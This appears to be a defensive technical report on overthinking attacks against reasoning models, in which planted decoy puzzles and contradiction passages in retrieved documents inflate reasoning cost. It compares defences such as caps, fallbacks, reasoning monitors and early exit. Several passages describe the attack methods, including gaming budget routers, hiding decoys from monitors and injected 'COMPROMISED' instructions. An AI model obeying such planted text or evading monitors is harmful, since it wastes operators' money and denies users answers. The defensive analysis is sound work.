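A cap chosen for one model may be useless or harmful on another. GPT-5 and o1 average almost the same number of tokens on clean FreshQA questions, but the decoy raises GPT-5's average to only about 3,600, so a 4,000-token cap would not stop the average poisoned request. Qwen-Plus averaged 2,252 tokens on clean HotpotQA questions, so a 2,000-token cap would stop many ordinary requests. An 8,000-token cap would reduce Qwen-Plus's amplification from contradiction passages from 24.7× to about 3.6×.

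### Separate caps for easy and hard questions

Requests that exceed a cap are mostly those that need the most reasoning. The table uses o1's average clean token counts for different kinds of question. Its figures depend on the assumption that token counts for each kind vary around their average by the same proportion as FreshQA's, which an operator would need to check. The last three rows are MuSR tasks.

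| Kind of question | Average reasoning | Cut off by a 2,000 cap | Cap that cuts off 2.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 162 | 0.03% | 570 |
| FreshQA | 565 | 2.6% | 2,000 |
| Finding an object | 720 | 5% | 2,550 |
| Assigning people to tasks | 1,180 | 15% | 4,200 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 17% | 4,600 |

Suppose that nine in ten questions resemble SQuAD and the rest resemble the murder mysteries. A 2,000-token cap then cuts off only 1.8% of all requests, but nearly all of these are mysteries, and one mystery in six gets no answer. Users with hard questions are also likely to benefit most from a reasoning model. The operator should report the cut-off rate for each kind of question, because the overall rate doesn't show how often hard questions go unanswered.

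Separate caps protect easy questions better without stopping more requests. If half the questions resemble SQuAD and half are mysteries, caps of 570 and 4,600 tokens stop 2.6% of each. A single cap of 3,500 stops about the same share overall, but the stopped requests are all mysteries, so more than 5% of mysteries are stopped. It also lets an attack on a SQuAD question use 3,500 tokens, an amplification of about 22×, compared with 3.5× under the separate cap. If attacks fall equally on both kinds, a poisoned request can use at most 3,500 tokens on average with one cap and about 2,600 with two.

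The application should choose the cap from the user's question or the product feature in use, before it reads any retrieved text. Otherwise an attacker could plant text that makes an easy question look hard, so that it gets a higher cap.

### From extra cost to missing answers

With a cap of 2,000 reasoning tokens, most poisoned FreshQA requests to o1 would end while the model was still working on the injected puzzle. The operator would save about 21 cents on each, but the user would lose an answer they would have received without the cap. If 4% of requests retrieve a poisoned wiki page, up to 4% of all requests would fail.

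A hard cap also makes the attacker's job easier. To block answers, an attacker only has to make the model reach the cap, whereas running up a bill requires causing as much reasoning as possible. A smaller puzzle is enough, and the model no longer has to finish it and return a normal-looking answer. Someone who wants to stop an assistant from answering questions about a product or a news event could plant such text in the pages it usually retrieves.

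The cap does make the attack less stealthy. Users who get no answer may complain, and a sudden rise in cut-off responses is easier to notice than a gradual rise in spending. But if a missing answer hurts a service more than a 21-cent overcharge, a cap without a fallback could do more damage than the original attack.

### Fallbacks and their costs

A call that reaches the cap is still billed, so the fallback adds to the cost. The table starts from a poisoned FreshQA request that has already cost 14.1 cents when it reaches a 2,000-token cap. Every row uses Astra's prices except the one for the non-reasoning model, which uses GPT-4o's prices from early 2025. In practice, forcing an answer requires an open model, so that row shows only the relative cost.

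| Fallback | Added cost | Total | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user | None | 14.1 cents | No answer |
| Force an answer | 0.3 cents | 14.4 cents | Answer with little reasoning about the question |
| Use a non-reasoning model | 2.0 cents | 16.1 cents | Direct answer from the same documents |
| Retry without suspect documents | 8.4 cents on average, 13.8 at most | 22.5 cents on average, 27.9 at most | Normal answer if the other documents contain the facts |
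| Repeat the same request | Up to 14.1 cents | Up to 28.2 cents | Probably another cut-off |
| Repeat it without a cap | 34.9 cents | 49.0 cents | Usually a correct answer |

The last two rows show how ordinary error handling can cancel the savings from a cap, because many programs automatically retry failed requests. Three identical calls at the cap cost about 42 cents, more than one uncapped call, and may still produce no answer. Raising the limit for the retry makes sense when an ordinary question needed more tokens, but under attack the operator pays for both the failed call and the full reasoning on the decoy.

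A capped call plus one capped retry still has a fixed maximum cost. For input price a, output price b, input lengths N₁ and N₂, and caps C₁ and C₂, it is

(a(N₁ + N₂) + b(C₁ + C₂)) / 1,000,000.

The application should therefore allow only one retry and turn off any automatic retries in the provider's software library.

Retrying without the suspect documents removes the cause of the problem, but the application first has to identify them. Reaching the cap is weak evidence of an attack, because among 1,000 requests with 1% poisoned, a 2,000-token cap would stop about 26 clean requests and at most 10 poisoned ones. The simplest rule is to drop every document that outsiders can edit and answer from the rest. The table's 8.4-cent figure for a retry is based on remaining text as long as the original article. If nothing useful remains, the model can only answer from memory, and the application should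 tell the user so.

Logs can narrow the search for injected text. If 2.6% of questions normally reach the cap, two unrelated questions that share a document would both reach it by chance about 0.07% of the time. But questions about the same document are often similarly hard, so two cut-offs are a reason to inspect the document but not enough to delete it automatically.

The non-reasoning model costs less and keeps all the documents. Like a relevance filter, it needs a short output limit because it still reads the decoy. The choice of model matters because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off, while AWS describes a setting that disables it on Claude Sonnet 5.

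Clean requests that reach the cap also add the cost of the fallback. In the FreshQA example, a 2,000 cap lowers average clean reasoning by about 22 tokens, which saves 0.09 cents per request. Sending the 2.6% of requests that reach the cap to the non-reasoning model adds 0.05 cents on average, so the cap still saves a little money overall. Retrying those requests on Astra instead could add as much as 0.36 cents on average, because a hard question may well reach the cap again.

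For fact lookups, the non-reasoning model is probably the best first fallback, because it uses few tokens and the answer rarely depends on long reasoning. For questions that combine evidence from several places, a retry on trusted documents is more likely to be worth the extra tokens. If that also fails, the application should tell the user that it could not finish and link to the documents it found. At 100 tokens a second, the first call reaches a 2,000-token cap in 20 seconds and an average retry takes another six, so the user waits about 26 seconds, compared with more than 70 for the uncapped attack.

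## Choosing the model, its effort setting and a budget for each question

A hard cap takes effect only after a model has used up its allowance. An operator can also make long reasoning less likely by choosing a model that reasons little or by asking a model to reason less. Neither measure guarantees a maximum, so the application still needs a cap.

### Questions that need little reasoning

The answer to many retrieval questions is a single fact stated outright in one document. A non-reasoning model can often answer these questions, and it has no hidden reasoning for an attacker to lengthen.

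*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens reasoning models waste on prompts that need hardly any thought. Its 150 prompts include questions about documents that do not exist, questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and sums whose figures conflict. Reasoning models generated up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. When the prompt included guidance, such as an instruction to decline unanswerable questions, they still generated 2 to 20 times as many.

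One of the prompts works much like a contradiction passage. It describes a recipe that uses 200 mL of milk, with 60% in the batter and the rest split equally between frosting and glaze, but gives the frosting 70 mL when an equal split would give it 40 mL. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified the conflict early, then continued for more than 29,000 tokens. When instructed to avoid such traps, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

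The factor of 70 is close to a worst case, because Bamgbose and colleagues designed the prompts to trigger unnecessary reasoning. Their accuracy results are mixed. GPT-4o did better than the reasoning models in most categories when answers had to arrive within 1,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better on average with guidance and no token limit.

Kumar and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so their results do not show whether FreshQA or SQuAD questions need one. An operator can find out by running a hundred logged questions and their documents through both a reasoning and a non-reasoning model and comparing the answers. At early-2025 prices, running them through GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, would cost about $2 if the documents were as long as FreshQA's. If the non-reasoning model does as well on fact lookups, the application can send those questions to it and keep the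 reasoning model for the rest.

### Newer models under attack

Kumar and colleagues conclude in their revised paper that newer models are more vulnerable to decoys. Under attack on FreshQA, o3-mini (January 2025) used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 (August 2025) used about 3,600, while Claude 3.7 (February 2025) used 1,710 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) used 3,900. The paper gives the increase from o3-mini to GPT-5 as 1.3×, but the token counts yield 1.7×. Its figure of 2.3× for Claude matches the token counts.

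The trend for OpenAI's models depends on where the comparison starts and which questions it uses. The table shows reasoning tokens under the same kind of attack on all five sets of questions. The last three columns are MuSR tasks.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Murder mysteries | Finding an object | Assigning people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7,150 | 7,440 | 7,710 | 7,320 | 7,540 |
| o3-mini | 2,180 | 4,900 | 4,920 | 4,370 | 4,430 |
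| o4-mini | 3,680 | 3,310 | 3,710 | 3,530 | 3,720 |
| GPT-5 | 3,610 | 2,940 | 5,770 | 4,280 | 6,180 |

o1 is older than o3-mini and used more tokens than GPT-5 on every set. From o3-mini to GPT-5, the count rose on FreshQA but fell by 40% on SQuAD, and the average over all five sets rose by only about 10%. The results don't show that OpenAI's models are getting steadily worse, but they do show that an operator can't count on a newer model to ignore decoys.

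The paper's price comparison also needs correcting. It lists Fable 5 at more than 16 times the price of Claude 3.7 per million tokens ($50 against $3). The $50 is an output price, but the $3 appears to be Claude 3.7's input price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched at $15 per million output tokens, which makes the ratio 3.3. The reasoning for a poisoned question then costs about 2.6 cents on Claude 3.7 and 19.5 cents on Fable 5, a 7.6-fold increase rather than the 38-fold increase the paper's prices would imply.

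For OpenAI's models, the paper compares $4.40 for o3-mini with $10 for GPT-5, which appear to be output prices. Reasoning on a poisoned FreshQA question would cost 1 cent on o3-mini, 3.6 cents on GPT-5 and 43 cents on o1. A model's price can therefore matter more than how readily it works on a decoy.

A model's size is also a poor guide. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted tasks together with instructions that conflicted with the user's request, to cause wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more easily distracted than the 4-billion-parameter one. On general-knowledge questions, a planted competition mathematics problem raised DeepSeek-R1's output from 941 tokens to 4,928, while Claude 3.7's fell slightly, from 887 to 845. Among the nine models that Kumar and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 also used the fewest tokens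 under attack on FreshQA and SQuAD, but R1 used the fewest on MuSR, so operators should compare candidate models on their own questions.

### Effort settings

An effort setting lets the developer choose how much the model reasons on each request, with levels such as low, medium and high. Kumar and colleagues tested o1 at each level on five FreshQA questions with a context-agnostic decoy. The table adds the cost of the poisoned reasoning at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price.

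| Effort | Clean reasoning | Poisoned reasoning | Amplification | Cost of poisoned reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 | 4,940 | 14.3× | 19.8 cents |
| Medium | 751 | 7,313 | 9.7× | 29.3 cents |
| High | 806 | 10,176 | 12.6× | 40.7 cents |

Compared with high effort, low effort halves both the number of reasoning tokens the model produces on poisoned input and the bill. Its amplification is still the worst of the settings because reasoning on clean input falls as well. Even with only five questions, the difference in tokens on poisoned input is too large to be noise. The 95% intervals are roughly 4,100 to 5,800 at low effort and 8,900 to 11,400 at high effort.

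Most of the saving from low effort comes from ordinary traffic. Moving from medium to low saves about 400 tokens on a clean request and 2,400 on a poisoned one. If 1% of requests are poisoned, they account for only 24 tokens of the average saving per request. Low effort is therefore worth trying even if an operator doubts anyone will attack, as long as the answers remain good enough.

Low effort also allows a lower cap. Lognormal curves fitted to the clean token counts suggest that a cap of about 1,800 tokens at medium effort, or 1,000 at low, would cut off 2.6% of clean requests. These numbers are very rough because they come from five questions, but an operator can redo the calculation from logs after changing the effort setting.

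Kumar and colleagues did not report o1's accuracy at each effort level. On the trick questions in *DNR Bench*, effort made little difference to accuracy. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B answered 39% correctly at low effort, 37% at medium and 41% at high, averaged over all the prompts. This may not hold for questions that combine many clues, where longer reasoning can help more.

### Asking for shorter reasoning

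The developer can also instruct the model to be brief. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the contradiction passages, tested three such instructions. The first said only "Be concise." The second, chain of draft, asked for a minimal draft of each reasoning step, in five words at most. The third asked the model to reason step by step in fewer than a stated number of tokens. The table shows amplification on HotpotQA.

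| Model | No instruction | Be concise | Chain of draft | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8× | 8.6× | 8.5× | 14.6× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9× | 4.5× | 4.4× | 5.6× |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7× | 3.3× | 2.9× | 3.5× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4× | 5.4× | 5.4× | 7.8× |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.6× | 3.4× | 3.9× | 2.1× |

Every instruction reduced amplification on every model, and adding one takes only a sentence. On Qwen-Plus, Gemini and GPT-5.1, "Be concise" reduced amplification more than the TrustRAG-style filter did. Chain of draft removed 92% of the added reasoning on Qwen-Plus, but only 62% on DeepSeek-R1 and 43% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

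The stated budget worked best on GPT-5.1 and worst on the other four models. Zhang and colleagues write that instruction with a variable, B, in place of the number, so an operator has to find a suitable value by testing. A model may also treat the number as a goal, so a generous budget could encourage extra reasoning.

It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues remeasured clean reasoning with each instruction in place. If they divided by the original clean average, then with chain of draft Qwen-Plus used about 6,600 tokens per poisoned question and DeepSeek-R1 about 3,200. If they used a new, shorter clean average, the counts were lower. In either case, the model with the smaller ratio may well use more tokens.

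Accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved. On DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 72% under attack to 81% with each instruction. The main exception was Gemini with a stated budget, whose accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. If that test also used 200 questions, the fall is just large enough to be statistically significant. Because the poisoned text seems to have supplied the correct answer, these figures can't be used to predict accuracy on clean requests.

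Bamgbose and colleagues found that instructions can have side effects. Some of their prompts describe a hard problem in passing and then ask something simple, such as how the model is doing. GPT-4o handled 84% of these correctly without guidance, but only 8% when given instructions about unanswerable and missing questions. In the cases they examined, GPT-4o with the instructions no longer answered the simple question.

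For contradiction passages, a specific instruction may work better than a general request for brevity. The developer could tell the model to report the competing figures and stop if comparing the sources once doesn't resolve a disagreement. The milk recipe suggests that naming the trap can help, but it is only one example. The instruction belongs in the developer's part of the prompt, separate from the retrieved text. An attacker can still plant a request for thorough checking, so the test should include poisoned text with such a request.

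### Estimating a budget from the question

A single budget instruction for all traffic has the same weakness as a single cap, because a budget that suits quick lookups is too small for harder questions. An application can instead estimate a budget for each question. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on trusted text, such as the user's question, and point to *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Tingxu Han and colleagues. The stated-budget instruction tested on contradiction passages also comes from that paper.

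An operator can build a simple budget estimator from its logs. The operator sorts past questions into a few kinds and records how many reasoning tokens each kind used with reviewed, clean documents. A small classifier then assigns each new question to a kind before the application retrieves anything. The application gives the model a token budget that covers most questions of that kind when the documents are clean, and enforces a somewhat higher cap in case the model ignores the budget.

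For example, a user might ask what year the first human landed on Mars. The classifier sees only the question and labels it a fact lookup. If the operator's lookups resemble o1's clean FreshQA requests, about 90% of them need fewer than 1,200 reasoning tokens, so the application states a budget of 1,200 and enforces a cap of 2,000. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, the clean question took 384 reasoning tokens, and the context-agnostic decoy raised that to 10,624. At Astra's price, those 10,624 tokens would cost 42 cents, but the cap limits the reasoning cost to 8 cents.

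Now suppose the classifier also reads the retrieved article. The article contains a Markov decision process with three states and an instruction to solve it first, so the classifier may label the request a long calculation. If the budget for long calculations is 15,000 tokens, the application has given the model enough tokens to solve the whole decoy. Kumar and colleagues warn that manipulated text can make a system select a more expensive effort level, citing *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) by Avital Shafran and colleagues. The same problem arises when a router, a program that picks a model for each request, bases its choice on retrieved text.

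Even the length of the retrieved text is unsafe to use for these choices, because an attacker can make a page longer. Letting a model adjust its own effort has a similar weakness, since its input includes the planted text along with the question.

However, it may not be clear from a question how much work its documents will require. "Who is the murderer?" is short and simple, but o1 uses about 1,300 reasoning tokens to answer it from a story. The average question has about 15 tokens in MuSR and 12 in FreshQA, so length alone would not separate the two. The part of the product in use is often a better guide to the budget. A contract-comparison page needs a larger budget than a search box, whatever the user types. The estimate can also draw on documents that only trusted staff can edit, because outsiders can't use them to change it.

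The estimator should cost much less than it saves. A classifier's input of 200 tokens of instructions and a short question would cost about 0.04 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's price. Sol is a poor choice for this task because developers can't turn off its reasoning, and a small non-reasoning model can choose between three or four labels.

### Training models to ignore planted tasks

An operator who runs an open-weight model can also train it to ignore decoys. Zhang, Xu and colleagues inserted mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks into ordinary prompts and collected responses from several reasoning models. A judge model sorted the responses by whether they stayed on the user's task. After further filtering, the researchers used about 5,100 good responses for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. They used another 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses for direct preference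 optimization, which makes the good response in each pair more likely relative to the bad one.

The table shows results on the general-knowledge questions. Every column except the clean token counts is for questions with planted tasks. Token counts include both reasoning and answers. The counts before training are averages over five kinds of planted task and may not match the paper's own baseline exactly.

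| Model | Accuracy, before → after training | Tokens, clean | Tokens, before training | Tokens, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30% → 39% | 1,590 | 4,430 | 3,110 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14% → 61% | 1,100 | 2,710 | 1,920 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 58% | 1,790 | 2,360 | 2,180 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7% → 55% | 2,180 | 5,250 | 12,140 |

The accuracy gains are large, and nearly all come from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But token use fell only modestly on three models and more than doubled on Phi-4. On a separate instruction-following test, token use rose on all four models.

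The planted tasks in these experiments were meant to make the model answer wrongly, and the training rewarded responses that avoided that. A model can meet this goal and still spend thousands of tokens discussing the planted task, or even solving it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to limit cost. To defend against longer reasoning, the training would probably need to reward responses that answer correctly and dismiss the planted task quickly. An operator could build preference pairs for this by marking the shortest correct response to each poisoned prompt as chosen and the longest as rejected. The training set should also include difficult clean questions with full-length reasoning, so that the model does not learn to be brief about everything.

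Zhang, Xu and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to train reasoning models, makes distraction worse. They base this on a comparison of two versions of the OLMo-2 model, but their table, as labeled, shows the opposite result. The column labels may be swapped, since the text and caption agree. Until that is confirmed, the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

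Customers of a hosted model generally can't change how it treats planted tasks, so they depend on the provider's training. They can still run the same decoys against each new version and compare accuracy and token use.

### Less reasoning and other attacks

Reducing reasoning could make a model more vulnerable to injected text that tries to make it leak data or take harmful actions. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that o1-preview and o1-mini generally resisted attacks better when they reasoned longer. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained the right answer and injected instructions to output "COMPROMISED". In many of the tests, the attack success rate approached zero as reasoning increased. The paper also describes a "think less" attack, which tries to cut the model's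 reasoning short.

However, extra reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find requests that did not clearly break them. In some cases, attacks initially succeeded more often as reasoning increased, perhaps because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using budget forcing to set the reasoning at between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, one of them, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions in its final answers to ignoring about 75%. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the developer's prompt, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data, because longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply that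 rule. Resistance to openly harmful requests barely changed.

The result reversed when they judged the reasoning instead of the answer. On R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning was free of the injected material fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. Part of this decline follows from probability alone. If each token has at least a probability p of introducing such material, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

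1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p at one in 10,000, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

For overthinking attacks, the reasoning is more relevant than the answer. A model that solves a decoy but leaves it out of the answer seems to have resisted the injection if only the answer is checked, yet the attack has succeeded. Checking the reasoning is also imperfect, because a model may repeat an injected instruction only to reject it. Wu and colleagues add that hiding the reasoning does not remove the danger if the model can call tools while it reasons, since a harmful call takes effect before there is an answer to check.

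How much protection a model loses at low effort may depend on how robust it already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and proposes that it helps most when the attacked input resembles the training data. If so, cutting reasoning would weaken a model trained against injections more than one that follows them anyway. The paper also suggests that even light fine-tuning on attacked data can increase the robustness gained from each additional reasoning token.

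A moderate cut in reasoning may cause only a small loss. QwQ-32B gained about 40 percentage points as its budget grew 160-fold, or a little over seven doublings. If each doubling contributed equally, halving the reasoning would lose five or six points. The loss may be larger at some budgets, and o1's low setting cut reasoning on clean inputs by slightly more than half.

How much those points matter depends on what the application can do. If it only shows text to the user, an operator may accept a few more successful injections for a lower bill. If it can send email or change files, a single successful injection could cost far more than the tokens saved. Before lowering the effort setting in such an application, the operator should test both the old and new settings with injected instructions that target those tools.

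## Monitoring the reasoning and stopping it early

A hard cap stops the model at the same point whether it is solving a planted puzzle or close to answering a difficult question. A monitor could stop the puzzle early and let the model finish answering the difficult question. But it has to read the reasoning as the model produces it, and customers of closed commercial models usually don't have that access.

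### Who can see the reasoning

| Party | What it can see | Defences it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | Token count at the end, perhaps a summary | Limits set in advance, checks on finished requests |
| Host of an open-weight model | Full reasoning, token probabilities, internal activations | Text monitors, early exit, PD³F, RADAR |
| Provider of a closed model | The same for its own models, plus traffic from many customers | The same, if it chooses to |

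According to Kumar and colleagues, providers hide the raw reasoning because it could distract users and help others copy the model. The customer learns the token count too late to stop the run. A summary of the reasoning can still help afterwards. If the summary for a question about Mars mentions a Markov decision process, the operator has good reason to inspect the documents retrieved for that answer.

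A host can read each token as the model produces it and stop the generation at any point. The host can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and the internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to produce each token.

A provider can do all this with its own models, but it can't easily tell the user's question from the rest of the prompt unless the developer marks the retrieved text. The customer also can't choose or adjust the provider's monitor. An operator who wants to run one of the kinds of monitor described below therefore needs an open-weight model.

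### Comparing the reasoning with the question

Kumar and colleagues propose having a small model or simple rules check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, but did not test this. Their published examples suggest the signs can be obvious. In one, the model calculates the values in the decoy and then reminds itself to insert "true" into the answer without mentioning the calculation. In another, a coding agent asked for a blackjack game uses 9,693 reasoning tokens instead of 215, and starts by working through lists of states and rewards.

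After every 500 reasoning tokens, the host's software could send those tokens and the user's question to a small non-reasoning model, which answers yes or no to whether the reasoning still serves the question. The software stops the reasoning after two "no" answers in a row. The small model should not see the retrieved text, because a planted instruction to solve the puzzle first could lead it to count the puzzle as part of the task.

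If the monitor stops a 7,000-token run at 1,000 tokens, it saves 6,000 tokens, or 86% of the reasoning. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, those tokens would cost 24 cents. The check costs in the table assume a price of $2 per million input tokens and 300 tokens of instructions and question per check. A host's real costs depend on its hardware, so these prices only give a sense of proportion.

| Text read at each check | Stop at 1,000 tokens | No stop in 7,000 tokens |
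|---|---|---|
| Newest 500 tokens | 0.3 cents | 2.2 cents |
| All reasoning so far | 0.4 cents | 11.3 cents |

Most clean requests finish after at most one check. The lognormal fit to o1's clean FreshQA reasoning gives an average of about 0.65 checks per request, which cost 0.1 cents. After a stop, the application still has to answer the user, and a retry on Astra costs 8.4 cents on average. Including the retry but not false alarms, a monitor that caught every decoy at 1,000 tokens would break even if about one request in 150 retrieved poisoned text.

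Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this general type in *Beyond Content Safety*. They collected 2,429 reasoning traces from ordinary problems and four attacks, and sorted the faults into six kinds, including loops, calculation errors and drifting from the goal. Their monitor is an ordinary language model with a prompt that describes these faults and warns against flagging normal exploration. It runs in parallel with the main model, reads each reasoning step, and interrupts the main model at the first faulty one.

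The monitor located the first faulty step with 92% accuracy, more than 17 percentage points better than existing checkers. It let about 98% of valid reasoning continue and kept token redundancy, a measure of wasted reasoning, at or below 0.29× under denial-of-service attacks. These results show that a text monitor can work during generation, but an operator would have to measure its detection rate for decoys in retrieved documents separately.

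For simple questions, a monitor that wrongly stops 2% of clean requests is only slightly better than a well-chosen token cap. In the FreshQA example, a 2,000-token cap cuts off 2.6% of clean requests and saves 5,000 tokens of a 7,000-token attack, while the monitor saves 6,000. The difference is much larger for murder mysteries, where a cap that cuts off 2.6% of clean requests has to be about 4,600 tokens and saves only 2,400. Monitoring is therefore most useful for applications whose normal questions need a lot of reasoning.

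A check for drift would probably miss contradiction passages, because the model is still reasoning about the user's question. To catch them, the monitor would need to read several earlier chunks of reasoning and judge whether the newest one adds anything. A high count of hesitation words such as "Wait" may also be a warning sign. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches for inputs that increase both the length of the reasoning and the number of these words. However, ordinary hard questions also produce some hesitation.

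The small model needs a short output limit, as a relevance filter does. Kumar and colleagues also point to evidence that pressure from a prompt can make a model's reasoning more cryptic. An attacker might use this to hide the decoy from the monitor.

### Stopping once the model is confident

Early exit ends the reasoning once the model seems to have settled on an answer. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's reasoning at different points on competition mathematics problems and made it answer. The model answered about 75% of the problems correctly after at least one early cut, and 36.7% after a cut in the first half of its reasoning.

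Their method, DEER, watches for words such as "Wait", which often mark a change of approach. At each one, the software prompts the model for a final answer and measures its confidence. If the trial answer has n tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position i, the confidence is

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

If C exceeds a chosen threshold, the software ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer. Otherwise, the software discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning from where it left off. In one example, the model answered correctly after 1,037 tokens instead of more than 5,000.

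On four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, DEER shortened the reasoning by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. Some individual results were worse, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's fall from 82.5% to 77.5% on one mathematics contest, a difference of only two problems out of 40. The 2026 conference version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks, with average reductions in reasoning length of 19.1% to 80.1% and accuracy gains of 0.3 to 5.0 points.

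These results come from ordinary problems in mathematics, science and programming, so applying them to injected text requires some guesswork. A FreshQA question is easy once the model has read the article, so DEER might stop at the first "Wait", well before the model finishes a decoy. But the trial prompt refers only to "the final answer", so a model halfway through a decoy Sudoku might give the Sudoku's solution instead of answering the user. Restating the user's question in the trial prompt should reduce this risk. A decoy Markov decision process may also involve long calculations without a "Wait", so the host should add checks at fixed intervals.

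A contradiction passage supports several figures, so the model's confidence may stay below the threshold however long it reasons. Its confidence may also pass the threshold when the answer is wrong. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites findings that reasoning models are overconfident, especially about wrong answers, and become more so as they reason longer. Stopping at a confident trial answer therefore saves tokens, but the confidence is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

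Early exit also does not always use less compute than a fixed budget. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compare the two on sample questions from the operator's workload. Their procedure first sets a bound on the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly but early stopping does not. It then selects the exit rule or budget that meets the bound with the least compute, including the compute used to generate provisional answers. Neither approach was consistently better in their tests on four models and five benchmarks. An operator who uses this procedure against injected text should include poisoned documents in the sample, because the rule that uses the least compute on clean questions may not do so under attack.

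### Scheduling by past resource use

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses server measurements instead of the content of the reasoning. For each finished request, the defence records the running time, peak memory, peak processor use, and input and output lengths. It calculates how far the request's consumption exceeds the normal average and how closely its overall pattern resembles that of normal requests. Users whose requests look abnormal on both measures lose reputation, and the server gives them lower priority.

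Reputation also sets a soft limit on each user's output. The limit is

minimum + (current score / initial score) × (maximum − minimum),

where the minimum is twice the average output length. If the average is 500 tokens and the maximum is 16,000, a user whose score has fallen by half gets a limit of 8,500. Beyond that point, the software raises the probability of the token that ends the response, more strongly if the text repeats itself.

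In tests on six models, the detection score averaged 0.97 to 0.99 for each of three attacks, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. Under one attack, request throughput for normal users was nearly 500% higher than when the server handled requests in order of arrival. Without an attack, however, Llama 70B's request throughput fell 40%, from 0.63 to 0.38, so the paper's claim that normal traffic is largely unaffected does not hold for every model. Throughput rose on four of the other five models.

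PD³F is a poor fit for attacks through retrieved documents because it penalises the user who sent the request. When a public page contains a decoy, that user has done nothing wrong, and the attacker may never use the application. One poisoned page could lower the priority of hundreds of honest users. Keeping scores by document instead would penalise the poisoned page, but the tests did not cover that design.

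The tests also used Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, which were not trained to reason before answering. On a reasoning model, the host would instead have to raise the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the user still gets an answer.

### Detecting trouble from the model's attention

RADAR, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* in September 2026, tries to recognise harmful reasoning from the model's attention. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. RADAR sorts each run into one of four states:

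| State | What the model does | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Moves steadily to an answer | No return to an earlier conclusion |
| Effective reflection | Checks or corrects its work and makes progress | One to five rounds of reconsideration |
| Excessive reflection | Keeps revisiting similar doubts after it has a usable answer | More than five rounds, with little new information |
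| Persistent looping | Repeats the same text until it reaches the token limit | Phrases recur at least twice as often as normal |

The first attention measure, prompt attention share, describes how the model divides its attention between the prompt and the text it has already generated. The paper defines it as the prompt's share, but the printed formula adds up the attention on generated text. The classifier can use either share because the two add up to one, but RADAR's correction has to use the right one, since one rises as the other falls.

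The second measure, cross-context token similarity, compares how the model spreads its attention over words that appear in both the prompt and the generated text. A score of 1 means that the attention patterns in the two places match. On one 14-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping.

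A simple classifier combines the trend in the first measure, the level of the second and the number of tokens so far. Across five open models, it identified the correct state 89.8% of the time. Operators mainly need to know whether a run is harmful, and the paper's appendix reports lower accuracy for that decision. At the 50% confidence threshold used in the main experiments, accuracy averaged 85% and fell to 75% on the 14-billion-parameter model.

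A monitor can detect an attack well before the model's text starts to repeat. The table shows average token positions for successful attacks. Recur pushes the model to keep reflecting on a wrong answer, LoopLLM adds text that causes repetition, and the missing-premise problems omit a fact needed to solve them.

| Attack | 50% confidence | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | Repetition begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
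| Recur | 75 | 1,052 | 1,911 | 994 |
| LoopLLM | 997 | 1,677 | 2,461 | 2,141 |
| Missing premise | 450 | 1,004 | 1,599 | 4,447 |

A host that waits for 90% confidence would miss the start of repetition in two of the three attacks. Acting at 50% gives an earlier warning but causes more mistakes on most of the models.

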